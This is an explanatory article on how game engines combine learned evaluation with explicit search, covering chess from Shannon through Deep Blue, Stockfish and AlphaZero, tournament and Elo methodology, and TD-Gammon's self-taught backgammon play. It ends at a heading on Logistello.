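# Learned intuition and explicit search: what game-engine tournaments show about how capable systems plan

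## How game engines choose moves and how they are compared

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess). The best engines are far stronger than any human and now play their serious games against other engines, in tournaments that run day and night.

Nearly every engine combines an evaluation of the current position with explicit search, which examines possible future moves step by step. Programmers can write the evaluation by hand, as rules and weights, or train a neural network to learn it from a large number of games. A trained network evaluates a position in one pass, without examining future positions one by one, so its evaluation can fairly be called "learned intuition".

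Fifty years of engine matches show how much learned intuition and explicit search have each added to playing strength, and how much computation each required. These results are relevant to how other capable systems might plan and what people could check about that planning. A person can inspect the tree of moves and scores that a search produces, but researchers can so far only partly interpret the many internal numbers that a network produces in a single pass.

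### Game trees and evaluation functions

A game tree represents every legal move in a position as a branch, every reply as a further branch, and so on until the game ends. Each position an engine examines is a node, and one move by one side is a ply. A computer can search the whole tree for noughts and crosses, which has 5,478 legal positions according to Plaat (2026) in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs. His figures for chess and Go are about 10^47 and 10^170. A middlegame position offers around 35 moves in chess and 200 in Go, so looking four plies ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences of moves in chess and 1.6 billion in Go.

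No program can follow all of that to the end. An engine stops at some depth and puts a number on whatever position it has reached, using an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead. For decades programmers wrote this function by hand as a weighted sum:

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s)

Here s is the position, each f measures one feature of it (the balance of pieces, the number of available moves, the safety of the king) and each c is a weight. Suppose a pawn counts 100 and each extra available move counts 5. A side with one extra pawn and four extra available moves scores 120, which an engine would usually display as +1.20, meaning 1.2 pawns.

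*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free and open-source chess engine, scored positions by a weighted sum of their features. Its developers had set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Such a sum is reliable only in quiet positions. For example, when one side's queen has just taken a defended pawn, that side appears to be a pawn ahead, although it is about to lose the queen. Stockfish therefore played out pending captures and checks before scoring a position.

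### Alpha-beta search

Once the end positions have scores, the engine works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Programmers call this rule minimax. Alpha-beta search gives the same answer as minimax but skips lines that cannot change the choice.

Plaat gives a two-ply example in which the engine has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the engine and worse for the opponent.

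1. The engine examines A. The replies lead to positions worth 3 and 6. The opponent would choose 3, so A is worth 3.
2. The engine turns to B. The first reply leads to a position worth 2.
3. The engine stops there and plays A. The opponent can already hold B down to 2, and A guarantees 3.

The engine skips the fourth position, which is called a cut-off, because no value there could make B better. The opponent would avoid the position if it were worth 100, and a value of −100 would only make B worse.

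With w moves in every position and a depth of d plies, minimax scores w^d end positions. Alpha-beta needs to score as few as w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For ten moves and six plies, that is 1,999 positions instead of a million. At best, alpha-beta can therefore search about twice as deep as minimax with the same effort.

Alpha-beta search depends on trying good moves first. If the engine had started with B in the example, it would have had to score all four positions. An alpha-beta engine therefore uses shallower searches and rules of thumb to guess which moves are promising. According to Plaat, strong programs try the best move first at more than 90% of nodes. Stockfish also used rules of thumb to extend promising lines and cut unpromising ones short. These cuts can miss a good move that plain alpha-beta would have found at the same depth.

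### Policy networks, value networks and Monte Carlo tree search

A value network takes a position and outputs who is likely to win. A policy network takes a position and outputs how promising each move is. AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it gets both outputs from one network:

(p, v) = f(s)

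The vector p holds a probability for every move. The number v is an estimate of the average result from position s, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A v of 0.2 corresponds to scoring 60% of the points.

AlphaZero feeds these outputs into Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree selectively by visiting moves that look promising more often. Go programmers developed the method in 2006. They had no good evaluation function, so their programs evaluated a position by playing many random games from it and averaging the results. AlphaZero uses the network's value instead of random games.

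*Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) divides each round of neural Monte Carlo tree search into three steps. First, the program moves down the existing tree, using a formula to choose a move at each node. It then adds a new position at the bottom, which the network evaluates. Finally, it updates the average values along the path. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) specifies that the value changes sign at every ply on the way back up, because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

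The formula tells the program to pick the move a with the largest total of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value found so far below that move. P is the policy network's probability for it. N(s,a) counts the visits the move has had, N(s) counts the visits to all moves in the position together, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Take a position with three moves and 100 visits so far, and set c to 2 (the numbers are invented):

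| Move | Q | P | Visits | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 79 | 2 × 0.60 × 10/80 = 0.150 | 0.350 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 19 | 2 × 0.35 × 10/20 = 0.350 | 0.400 |
| C | −0.30 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 × 0.05 × 10/3 = 0.333 | 0.033 |

A has the best average, but the program explores B because B has had few visits relative to the prior probability the network gave it. Suppose the new position it reaches scores badly, at −0.75. B's average drops to 0.01 and its total to 0.345. A's total is now 0.351, so the program explores A in the next round. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), which tests the same kind of search in chess, notes that the rule at first favours moves with a high prior probability and few visits, and in the long run favours moves with high value. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

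Averaging may have an advantage over minimax because, as Silver and colleagues argue, averaging over many positions tends to cancel a network's odd errors, while alpha-beta passes the largest error up to the root. That was a reasonable guess in 2017, but networks can also work well with alpha-beta. Stockfish has combined the two successfully since 2020, using a small, fast network called NNUE.

### Intuition and search are a matter of proportion

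Game engines differ in whether their judgement is learned, whether they search, and how many nodes they examine, and these can vary independently. People often describe AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish as intuition against search, which conflates the three. Giraffe, a chess program from 2015, learned its evaluation from self-play and used it inside an ordinary alpha-beta search. The early MCTS programs in Go searched heavily with hardly any learned judgement. A policy network that simply plays its highest-probability move has learned judgement and no search.

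In a 100-game chess match with a minute per move, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The result shows that better judgement can make up for a search nearly 900 times smaller. It doesn't show that judgement makes search unnecessary, because AlphaZero still used search.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, also uses search. It won two seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), in 2019 and 2020. All the neural engines that won top tournaments used search, but they differed from their rivals in how much they relied on the network and how much on the search tree.

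### Tournaments and game pairs

TCEC has run since 2010, and many people treat it as the unofficial world championship for engines. A season consists of leagues with promotion, and the top two engines in the highest league, the Premier Division, meet in a superfinal, usually of 100 games. The latest season, Season 29, ended in April 2026. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the superfinal, according to *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* on Chessdom, the chess news site that organises TCEC.

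Lichess' *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal* records that each side had 120 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, and the *Season 24 superfinal statistics* (2023) show an average game of just over four hours. Played one game at a time without a break, a superfinal takes about 17 days. In Season 24, 18% of the games ended in checkmate, and more than half ended under a rule that declares a draw. In the version TCEC used around 2018, this rule applied from move 35 once both engines had scored the position within 0.08 pawns of equality for five moves in a row.

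Equal hardware is harder to arrange than equal time. The rules from that period gave conventional engines a machine with 44 processor cores and neural engines a separate machine with two graphics cards. There is no exact way to equate processor cores with graphics cards, so the result of a match between the two kinds of engine always depends partly on the machines used.

The organisers also deliberately choose openings that favour one side. According to TCEC's openings FAQ, the normal starting position gives White an edge of only 0.15 to 0.20 pawns, and with openings that balanced, closely matched top engines at long time limits would draw close to 90% of their games. Without set openings, engines also repeat the same lines. In one 100-game test, 88% of the games fell into five opening categories. So the engines start from set positions a few moves into the game. In the Premier Division,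 one side typically starts with an advantage of 0.50 to 0.80 pawns, and in the superfinal the advantage sometimes exceeds 1.00.

To make the match fair, the engines play each opening twice with colours reversed, and the two games form a game pair. If both engines win with the favoured colour, the pair ends 1–1 and doesn't show which is stronger. If one engine wins with the favoured colour and draws with the other, it takes the pair 1.5–0.5. Raw win counts can therefore mislead. A loss from the worse side of an opening is cancelled out if the engine wins the return game, so Stockfish's 23 losses in the Season 29 superfinal are less surprising for a champion than they seem.

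Chess.com, the online chess site, runs its own Computer Chess Championship, with faster games that allow many more of them in the same time.

### Elo ratings and rating lists

An Elo rating turns match scores into a number for each player. Only the difference d between two players' numbers matters:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

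The formula can be rearranged to give the rating gap implied by a result: d = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score)). For a 60–40 win, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, its logarithm is 0.176, and the gap is about 70 points. Stockfish's 59–41 win implies a gap of 63 points.

Such a figure is more reliable when it is based on more games. The Leela Chess Zero project's page on TCEC lists the Season 26 superfinal as 31 wins, 52 draws and 17 losses for Stockfish. That 57–43 score corresponds to a lead of 49 Elo points, but the margin of error on the same page is also 49, so a hundred slow games between the two best engines in the field were barely enough to show which was better.

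Draws shrink the Elo gap between two engines. If 90 of 100 games are drawn and the other ten split 7–3, the score is 52–48 and the gap is 14 points. If all 100 games were decisive and split in the same proportion, the score would be 70–30 and the gap 147 points. An Elo gap therefore depends partly on the engines and partly on the event's openings and time limits, which affect how many games are drawn.

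Rating lists overcome the shortage of games by using thousands of faster ones. CCRL, a volunteer project, runs games at several speeds, including 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move, and 2 minutes plus 1 second. It adjusts the times so that different testers' computers match one reference processor. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Reckless at 4101 and Stockfish at 4093 in Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces. Each had played around 6,000 games, but error margins of 8 and 9 points leave their order uncertain. The same version of Stockfish has 3829 points on CCRL's list for Chess324, a related variant. The two lists have different zero points, so their ratings are not comparable and the 264-point gap does not measure a difference in strength.

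These two engines are less than 10 points apart on both lists, but they were 63 points apart in the TCEC superfinal. The engine versions, variants, speeds, hardware and openings all differed, so both results can be right. A list also averages results against many opponents, whereas a match measures one pairing. Because a list gives each player a single number, it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

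## Chess before neural networks, where deeper search won

For almost fifty years, chess programmers argued about how many moves a program should examine. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, distinguished "type A" programs, which examine every move to a fixed depth, from "type B" programs, which examine only the moves that seem worth exploring and follow those further.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, expected type A to be slow and weak. A position has about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side leads to about a billion end positions. A machine that scored one position per microsecond, which he called very optimistic, would take more than 16 minutes per move. It would also stop at exactly six plies, even halfway through an exchange of pieces. Strong human players search far more selectively, and Shannon cited an experiment by the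 Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master thought aloud about a position and considered 16 lines and 44 positions.

A type B program therefore needs one rule for when a position is quiet enough to score and another for which moves to explore. Shannon suggested giving high priority to checks, captures and attacks, less to defensive moves and little to the rest, with a stricter standard at greater depth. He also saw a danger in screening out moves that appear to give away a piece, because such moves are often very strong and the program has to search them to find that out.

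Shannon's estimate didn't allow for alpha-beta search, which came later. With 30 moves at each ply, a six-ply search has 729 million end positions. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta needs to score only 53,999 of them, which would take Shannon's imagined machine about a twentieth of a second. Real programs order moves less well, but alpha-beta still removed much of the case against type A search.

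### Chess 4.x and full-width search

Early programmers tried both strategies. The UC Irvine course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a type A program at Los Alamos that played a simplified game on a 6×6 board and took 12 minutes to search four plies. A type B program on a faster IBM machine searched four plies of full chess in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, type B remained more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A stronger.

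Chess 4.x, by David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University, did the most to change opinion. Their earlier versions searched only moves that seemed plausible, and won the first three US computer championships. For the 1973 championship they rewrote the program to examine every move to a set depth, which programmers call full-width search. Choosing plausible moves had taken time at every node, and a single wrong choice could lose a game. The new program spent that time searching. Alpha-beta pruning, good move ordering and a table of positions already examined kept the search time manageable, and Slate and Atkin no longer had to work out why the program had ignored an important move.

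Chess 4.x won the US title five times between 1973 and 1979, and the world computer title in 1977. Those titles are weak evidence for full-width search, since the program's selective versions had also been winning. The program's results against people are more convincing. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6* that in early 1976 Slate and Atkin put their program at about 1800 on the US rating scale, well below master level. A year later it won the Minnesota Open, a tournament for human players. In 1978 it played David Levy, an international master who had bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. Levy won the match and the bet but lost one game, which *Chess and Informatics* lists as the first a computer won against a master.

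Part of that improvement came from a faster mainframe. But full-width search had the advantage that a faster computer let the program search deeper without any new chess knowledge.

### How much an extra ply was worth

Ken Thompson measured the advantage of deeper search with Belle, a machine he and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs from special-purpose chess circuits. He had Belle play copies of itself that differed only in search depth, so any difference in results had to come from depth.

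*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarises two experiments with Belle. The first, published in 1982, used 20-game matches between versions whose search depths differed by one ply, from three plies up to eight. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, with no sign of diminishing returns. In the second, published in 1983, versions searching four to nine plies all played one another, again in 20-game matches. The average gain was 217 points per ply, and gains appeared to shrink from six plies onwards.

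Those gains are very large, since a lead of 246 rating points corresponds to scoring about 80%, but 20 games can't measure them precisely. In the first experiment, five-ply Belle scored 14.5 out of 20 against four-ply Belle, which implies a gap of 168 rating points. Heinz's formula for the margin of error gives a 95% range of about 20 to 425. Heinz checked all the published self-play experiments in chess and found that none had enough games to measure the differences reliably. He estimated that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match.

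He then ran such an experiment with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, playing 17,150 games at depths from five to 12 plies. This time the diminishing returns were statistically clear. In an enlarged version with 24,000 games, the gain per ply fell by about half, from 169 points at six plies to 84 at 12. As depth increased, the deeper version won less often and drew more often, but lost about as often.

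### HiTech and Deep Thought

In the 1980s, two teams at Carnegie Mellon University took different approaches to building a stronger chess machine. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, led work on HiTech, which combined fast search with special circuits that recognised patterns on the board. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student, put speed first. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals for his machine, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle about a thousand times faster.

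HiTech became a strong master, but Deep Thought overtook it. In 1988 Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game, and in 1989 it won all five of its games at the world computer championship, where HiTech also competed. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat Deep Thought easily in a two-game match that October, but in December it beat Levy 4–0. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, the team's article (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), appeared with the question of whether Kasparov would be the next to lose.

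Berliner's team also tested how search and knowledge interact. They made LoTech, a version of HiTech with less chess knowledge, and had both versions play at depths from four to nine plies. LoTech gained 232 points per ply and HiTech 195, plausibly because deeper search makes up for some of the missing knowledge. However, each match had only 16 games, so the difference could be chance.

Murray Campbell also worked on both of the rival teams. He left HiTech for Hsu's group in 1986, and he and Hsu joined IBM in 1989 to develop Deep Blue. The Chessprogramming wiki describes Campbell's main job there as developing the evaluation function.

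### How much of Deep Blue was brute force

Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in a rematch in May 1997. The rematch made history, but six games are too few to show which player was stronger. If Kasparov had drawn one of the games he lost, the rematch would have been tied.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who designed Deep Blue, describe a computer with 30 processors controlling 480 custom chess chips. It averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. Belle had searched about 160,000 a second, so Hsu had come close to the thousandfold speed-up he was aiming for. In three minutes, Deep Blue typically searched about 12 plies deep along every line it couldn't rule out.

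Deep Blue's design required this speed, but calling it brute force, as people often do, leaves out two important parts of the machine.

Deep Blue searched beyond its basic 12 plies in lines where a player had only one or very few good replies. Such positions added credit for the player under pressure, and the search went deeper once that player had enough. The program tracked each side's credit separately and limited how much could be used, which kept the tree from growing out of control. This was close to Shannon's advice to follow forcing lines further, added to a search that was otherwise mostly type A.

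Deep Blue's evaluation function also recognised more than 8,000 features, up from about 6,400 in the 1996 machine. The team had created and tuned most of them by hand. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others described complicated relations between pieces. The designers added several to address weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed in 1996. An ordinary program slows down with each feature it has to calculate, but Deep Blue's custom chips calculated many at once and skipped the slower part of the evaluation when a quick estimate was already decisive. This let the team include more chess knowledge without slowing the search as much.

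Campbell and colleagues credit Deep Blue's victory to search capacity, selective extensions, evaluation and other factors, including a database of grandmaster games. No published experiment removes each part in turn, so how much each contributed is unknown. Speed alone would probably have added less strength than expected, though. Thompson's rule of thumb in the early 1980s was 100 rating points per doubling of speed. Belle played at about 2200, so a machine nearly 800 times faster would have reached about 3150 by that rule. Deep Blue only narrowly beat a champion rated about 2850.

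### What hardware and software each contributed

Later engines offer a better test of how much speed was needed. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post by hippke on the online forum LessWrong, simulated slower computers by limiting the number of nodes searched by Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with a hand-written evaluation. The post used old benchmarks to convert between node limits and computer speeds. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's 1997 level on a 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. On a slightly faster Pentium, it examines about 6,000 positions a second, some 20,000 times fewer than Deep Blue.

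The experiment kept memory constant, which may overstate how strong an engine would be on a machine that old, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Stockfish played far better for each position it searched, partly because it cut short many lines that Deep Blue would have searched in full. After type A programs had prevailed, programmers brought type B's selectivity back within alpha-beta search, with better safeguards.

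How much hardware and software each contributed depends on how one asks the question. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, separates three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed two matches to tell them apart:

1. Run an old engine on the hardware of its day, and find how little computation a new engine needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for.
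2. Run a new engine on modern hardware, and find how much computation the old engine needs to beat it. This also includes the benefit of adapting to bigger machines.

A comparison of Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, shows why both hardware and software are necessary. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 title using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over 1,000, so hardware appears to matter more for that goal. For playing at the 2015 level, software appears to matter more, because even enormous amounts of computation hardly bring the old engine up to that level.

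hippke, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), ran a smaller version of the second match. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running the engine. Software was therefore worth five doublings and hardware three. In rating points, the faster hardware closed 30–50% of the gap, depending on which estimate of the gap one uses. These were fast games, with at most 30 seconds a side, and Stockfish 13 already had a neural evaluation, so the result doesn't isolate progress in hand-written engines.

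In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Her estimates of how much of this gain came from hardware were very noisy but consistent with about half, partly because new programs and new computers often arrived together. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds steady progress on the Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. That year the list's testers changed to faster computers just as a new version of the engine Rybka took the lead. Grace notes that two other lists recorded a large jump without changing their hardware, so at least part of the Swedish jump was due to Rybka.

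Even in a test on equal hardware, some of the gains credited to software depended on having more computing power to develop it. Stockfish's developers use volunteers' machines to play thousands of test games before accepting a change, which programmers in 1995 couldn't have afforded. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge gained from this kind of testing where possible, or at least measure its influence. The same problem affects current estimates of progress in AI software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale, and that different statistical assumptions can change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

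### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of growing computation had beaten methods built around human knowledge of a subject. His first example was chess, where many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game and were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

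Sutton's essay contrasts general methods with built-in human knowledge. A better way to prune a search tree is a general method, so much of Stockfish's software progress supports his argument. Readers sometimes take the essay to mean that hardware matters and algorithms hardly do, but hippke's first experiment contradicts that reading, because better algorithms helped as much as two to three orders of magnitude more computation.

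The evaluation functions fit his account less well. Deep Blue had thousands of hand-made features, and Stockfish relied on a hand-written evaluation until 2020, long after TD-Gammon had learned its own evaluation in backgammon. For decades, the strongest chess programs combined human knowledge with search that improved with more computation. Shannon had considered a program that would adjust its evaluation weights according to its results, but thought the available methods impractical. Such methods remained uncompetitive in top-level chess for more than sixty years.

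The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, in "A Better Lesson". He argued that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, which has moved from hand-written features to the design of the network. The networks that transformed image recognition, for example, are designed to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also objected to relying on ever more computation when chips were no longer improving at their old rate.

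There is good evidence for his worry about cost. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained 49–94% of the improvement, which supports Sutton's account of the past. It also found that steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power, which makes his strategy expensive to continue. Chess engines show the same pattern. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, hippke put the gain from doubling an engine's computation at about 300 Elo points on very slow machines, 70 in the normal range and 30 after about ten doublings. By 2017, a chess programmer with a fast computer had much less to gain from a faster one than Thompson had with Belle, and so had more reason to look for a better evaluation.

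## Backgammon and Othello, where learned evaluation won early

Deep search takes far more computation in backgammon than in chess because of the dice, so backgammon programmers couldn't just wait for faster computers. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, instead put most of the computation into training an evaluation function before play began. By 1995 his program, TD-Gammon, was close to the level of the best human players.

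In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 checkers each around a track of 24 spaces. A player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the start. A win is worth one point, or two if the loser hasn't removed any checkers, and players call a two-point win a gammon. Either side can offer to double the stakes during the game, so players usually measure strength in points per game.

### How TD-Gammon learned

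TD-Gammon's first network took in 198 numbers that described the board but included no advice about how to play. It passed them through 40 hidden units, which are small calculations whose weights change during training, and then estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon. According to Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies*, 192 of the inputs showed how many checkers stood on each of the 24 spaces, with four numbers per colour for each space. The other six covered the checkers off the track and whose turn it was.

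The program scored the position after each of the 20 or so legal ways to play its roll, and chose the move that scored best. Tesauro called this a one-ply search and counted it as no look-ahead.

A game supplies only one result, at the end, and that result doesn't show which moves were good. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988) introduced three decades before "The Bitter Lesson", adjusts each estimate towards the next one. The next estimate is usually a little better, since it comes one roll closer to the end. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing a weight w:

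change in w = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σₖ λ^(t−k) × ∂Yₖ/∂w

Y is the network's estimate, α sets the size of the steps, and the sum runs over all positions k from the first to the current one, t. The last term measures how much the estimate for position k would change if w changed. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives older positions less of the correction. Take α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7, which Tesauro used, and invent the rest:

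1. The network puts White's winning chances at 0.50, 0.55 and then 0.65 in three successive positions. The latest difference is 0.10.
2. A small increase in w would raise the first estimate by 0.2 times that increase, and the second by 0.1 times. The sum is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.24.
3. The weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.24 = 0.0024.

This raises the first estimate by about 0.0005 and the second by about 0.0002. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, the results therefore come to affect the estimates for earlier positions.

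The network played both sides, starting from random weights, and its first games could last thousands of moves. Tesauro (1992) reports in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that the best network trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation. It then won 66.2% of 10,000 games against Gammontool, a typical commercial program, compared with about 1% before training. An identical network trained on a human expert's choices in more than 15,000 positions won 59.4%. The self-taught network also tied a 10,000-game match with Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

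Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade and the chance of being hit, to the input. The versions that played top humans therefore learned their evaluation from self-play, but with some human knowledge built in.

### Results against strong players

| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Search | Result against strong humans | Points per game |
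|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | 1 ply | −13 in 51 games | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | 2 plies | −7 in 38 games | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | 2 plies | −1 in 40 games | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 80 or 160 | 1,500,000 | 3 plies | +6 in 20 games | +0.30 |

These figures come from Sutton and Barto, who give both network sizes for version 3.0. The matches are far too short to establish the encouraging trend. A gammon after one double is worth four points, so one or two games could account for all of version 3.0's lead. In 1998, version 3.1 lost a 100-game match by eight points, mainly because it lost 32 points in a single game.

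A short match can be a misleading test of a program's strength. Hans Berliner's BKG beat the backgammon world champion in a short match in 1979, but Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played several versions of TD-Gammon, estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players. He estimated the loss at 0.66 points a game for the best commercial program before TD-Gammon and 0.20 to 0.25 for TD-Gammon 1.0.

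Analysis of individual moves gives better evidence than the match scores. Sutton and Barto report that Tesauro later compared version 3.1's decisions with those of top human players and found that the program had a "lopsided advantage" in moving checkers and a slight edge in doubling. His *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) concludes that the network's judgement rivalled that of human experts without look-ahead, and that the program surpassed the best of them with shallow look-ahead.

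### What the extra ply added

With a two-ply search, TD-Gammon first scored its own possible moves and kept the best four or five. For each one, it went through every roll the opponent could get, picked the opponent's best-looking reply to each roll, and averaged the resulting scores.

Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, measured how much a second ply of search helped TD-Gammon 2.1's network on about 800 test positions. With one ply, its moves lost an average of 0.0120 points each compared with the best available move. With two plies, they lost 0.0084, or 30% less. A player makes about 25 moves in a game, so the extra ply saved roughly 0.09 points per game.

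That gain was useful for a program approaching the best humans, but a better evaluation had improved play much more. By Robertie's estimates, TD-Gammon 1.0, which searched only one ply, was more than 0.4 points a game better than the best earlier commercial program.

TD-Gammon's remaining mistakes suggest where search was most useful. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, thought the program's judgement was "far better than mine" in complicated positions, but he could still find better moves in some technical positions by calculating. Tesauro expected a third ply of search to remove many of the program's endgame errors.

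### Why dice favour judgement over depth

Two dice can produce 21 distinct rolls (six doubles and 15 other combinations), and a backgammon player can play each roll in about 20 ways. A player who has already rolled therefore has about 20 moves to consider, but each further ply multiplies the number of positions by about 420. The opponent's turn brings the total to about 8,400, and the player's next turn brings it to about 3.5 million. Three plies of chess, at 35 moves each, produce only about 43,000 positions.

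Pruning also helps less in backgammon than in chess, where one strong reply can be enough to reject a move. The value of a backgammon move is an average over the opponent's 21 possible rolls, so a strong reply on one roll may hardly matter if the other 20 turn out well. Calculating a single line precisely has limited value for the same reason, since a particular sequence of two non-double rolls comes up only one time in 324.

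Chance also makes positions easier to evaluate. With perfect play, a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and moving one pawn can change the result. In backgammon, the true value is an average over future rolls, so moving one checker usually changes it only slightly. Tesauro argued that this smoothness makes the value easier for a network to learn.

TD-Gammon's estimates were still often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, yet it could distinguish moves that differed by a hundredth, as good play required. The positions it compared were very similar, so its errors largely cancelled out. Tesauro illustrates this with two moves whose true winning chances are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.719 and 0.621 still picks the better move, while the much closer estimates of 0.842 and 0.843 would lead it to pick the worse one.

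### Rollouts

A rollout evaluates a position by playing it to the end many times with different dice and averaging the results. The program chooses moves for both sides using its ordinary one-ply evaluation. The computation needed for full-width search grows exponentially with depth, but for a rollout it grows only in proportion to the length of the game. Go programmers later used random games similarly in early Monte Carlo tree search.

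Backgammon players first used rollouts to check moves after a game. For about 30 years, experts had played opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by moving a checker to a valuable space where the opponent could easily hit it. In 1992, Robertie published TD-Gammon rollouts that favoured a safer move with one of the back checkers. Some players tried the safer move successfully in tournaments, and within a few years nearly everyone had switched.

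These rollouts relied on the same imperfect network that suggested the moves. Experts had found that even intermediate-level programs usually gave reliable rollout results, perhaps because both sides made similar mistakes. But Galperin notes in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (1994) that a rollout can fail to improve on an evaluation that systematically overlooks an important strategy. His own early player used rollouts to choose moves during the game, and won 75% of its games against the evaluation function it was based on.

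The simulations required a lot of computation. The average results of candidate moves often differ by about 0.01 points, and the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. If results typically vary by about a point, it takes 10,000 games to reduce the standard error to 0.01. Tesauro and Galperin saved time by dropping moves that were clearly worse than the best move or practically equal to it. Even so, choosing one move took about a million simulated decisions, which they spread over 16 to 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer.

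TD-Gammon's full network was too slow for this, so they stopped its games after seven plies and used its estimate of the position reached. They called these truncated rollouts. The gains were large for strong and weak players alike:

| Player | Points lost per move, one ply | Points lost per move, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Simple network without hidden units | 0.040 | 0.012 |
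| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 0.0120 | 0.0018 |

The simple network was a poor intermediate player, but with full rollouts it played about as well as TD-Gammon did with one ply. TD-Gammon's own thorough truncated rollouts took 65 seconds a move. A faster version took 18 seconds and lost 0.0027 points per move, well below the 0.005 to 0.006 that Tesauro and Galperin estimated for the best humans. They advised some suspicion of TD-Gammon's results because the same network had produced the data used to grade them. For the simple networks, full games against TD-Gammon confirmed the improvement. Search still helped in backgammon, as long as it sampled possible futures instead of trying to list them all.

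### Logistello

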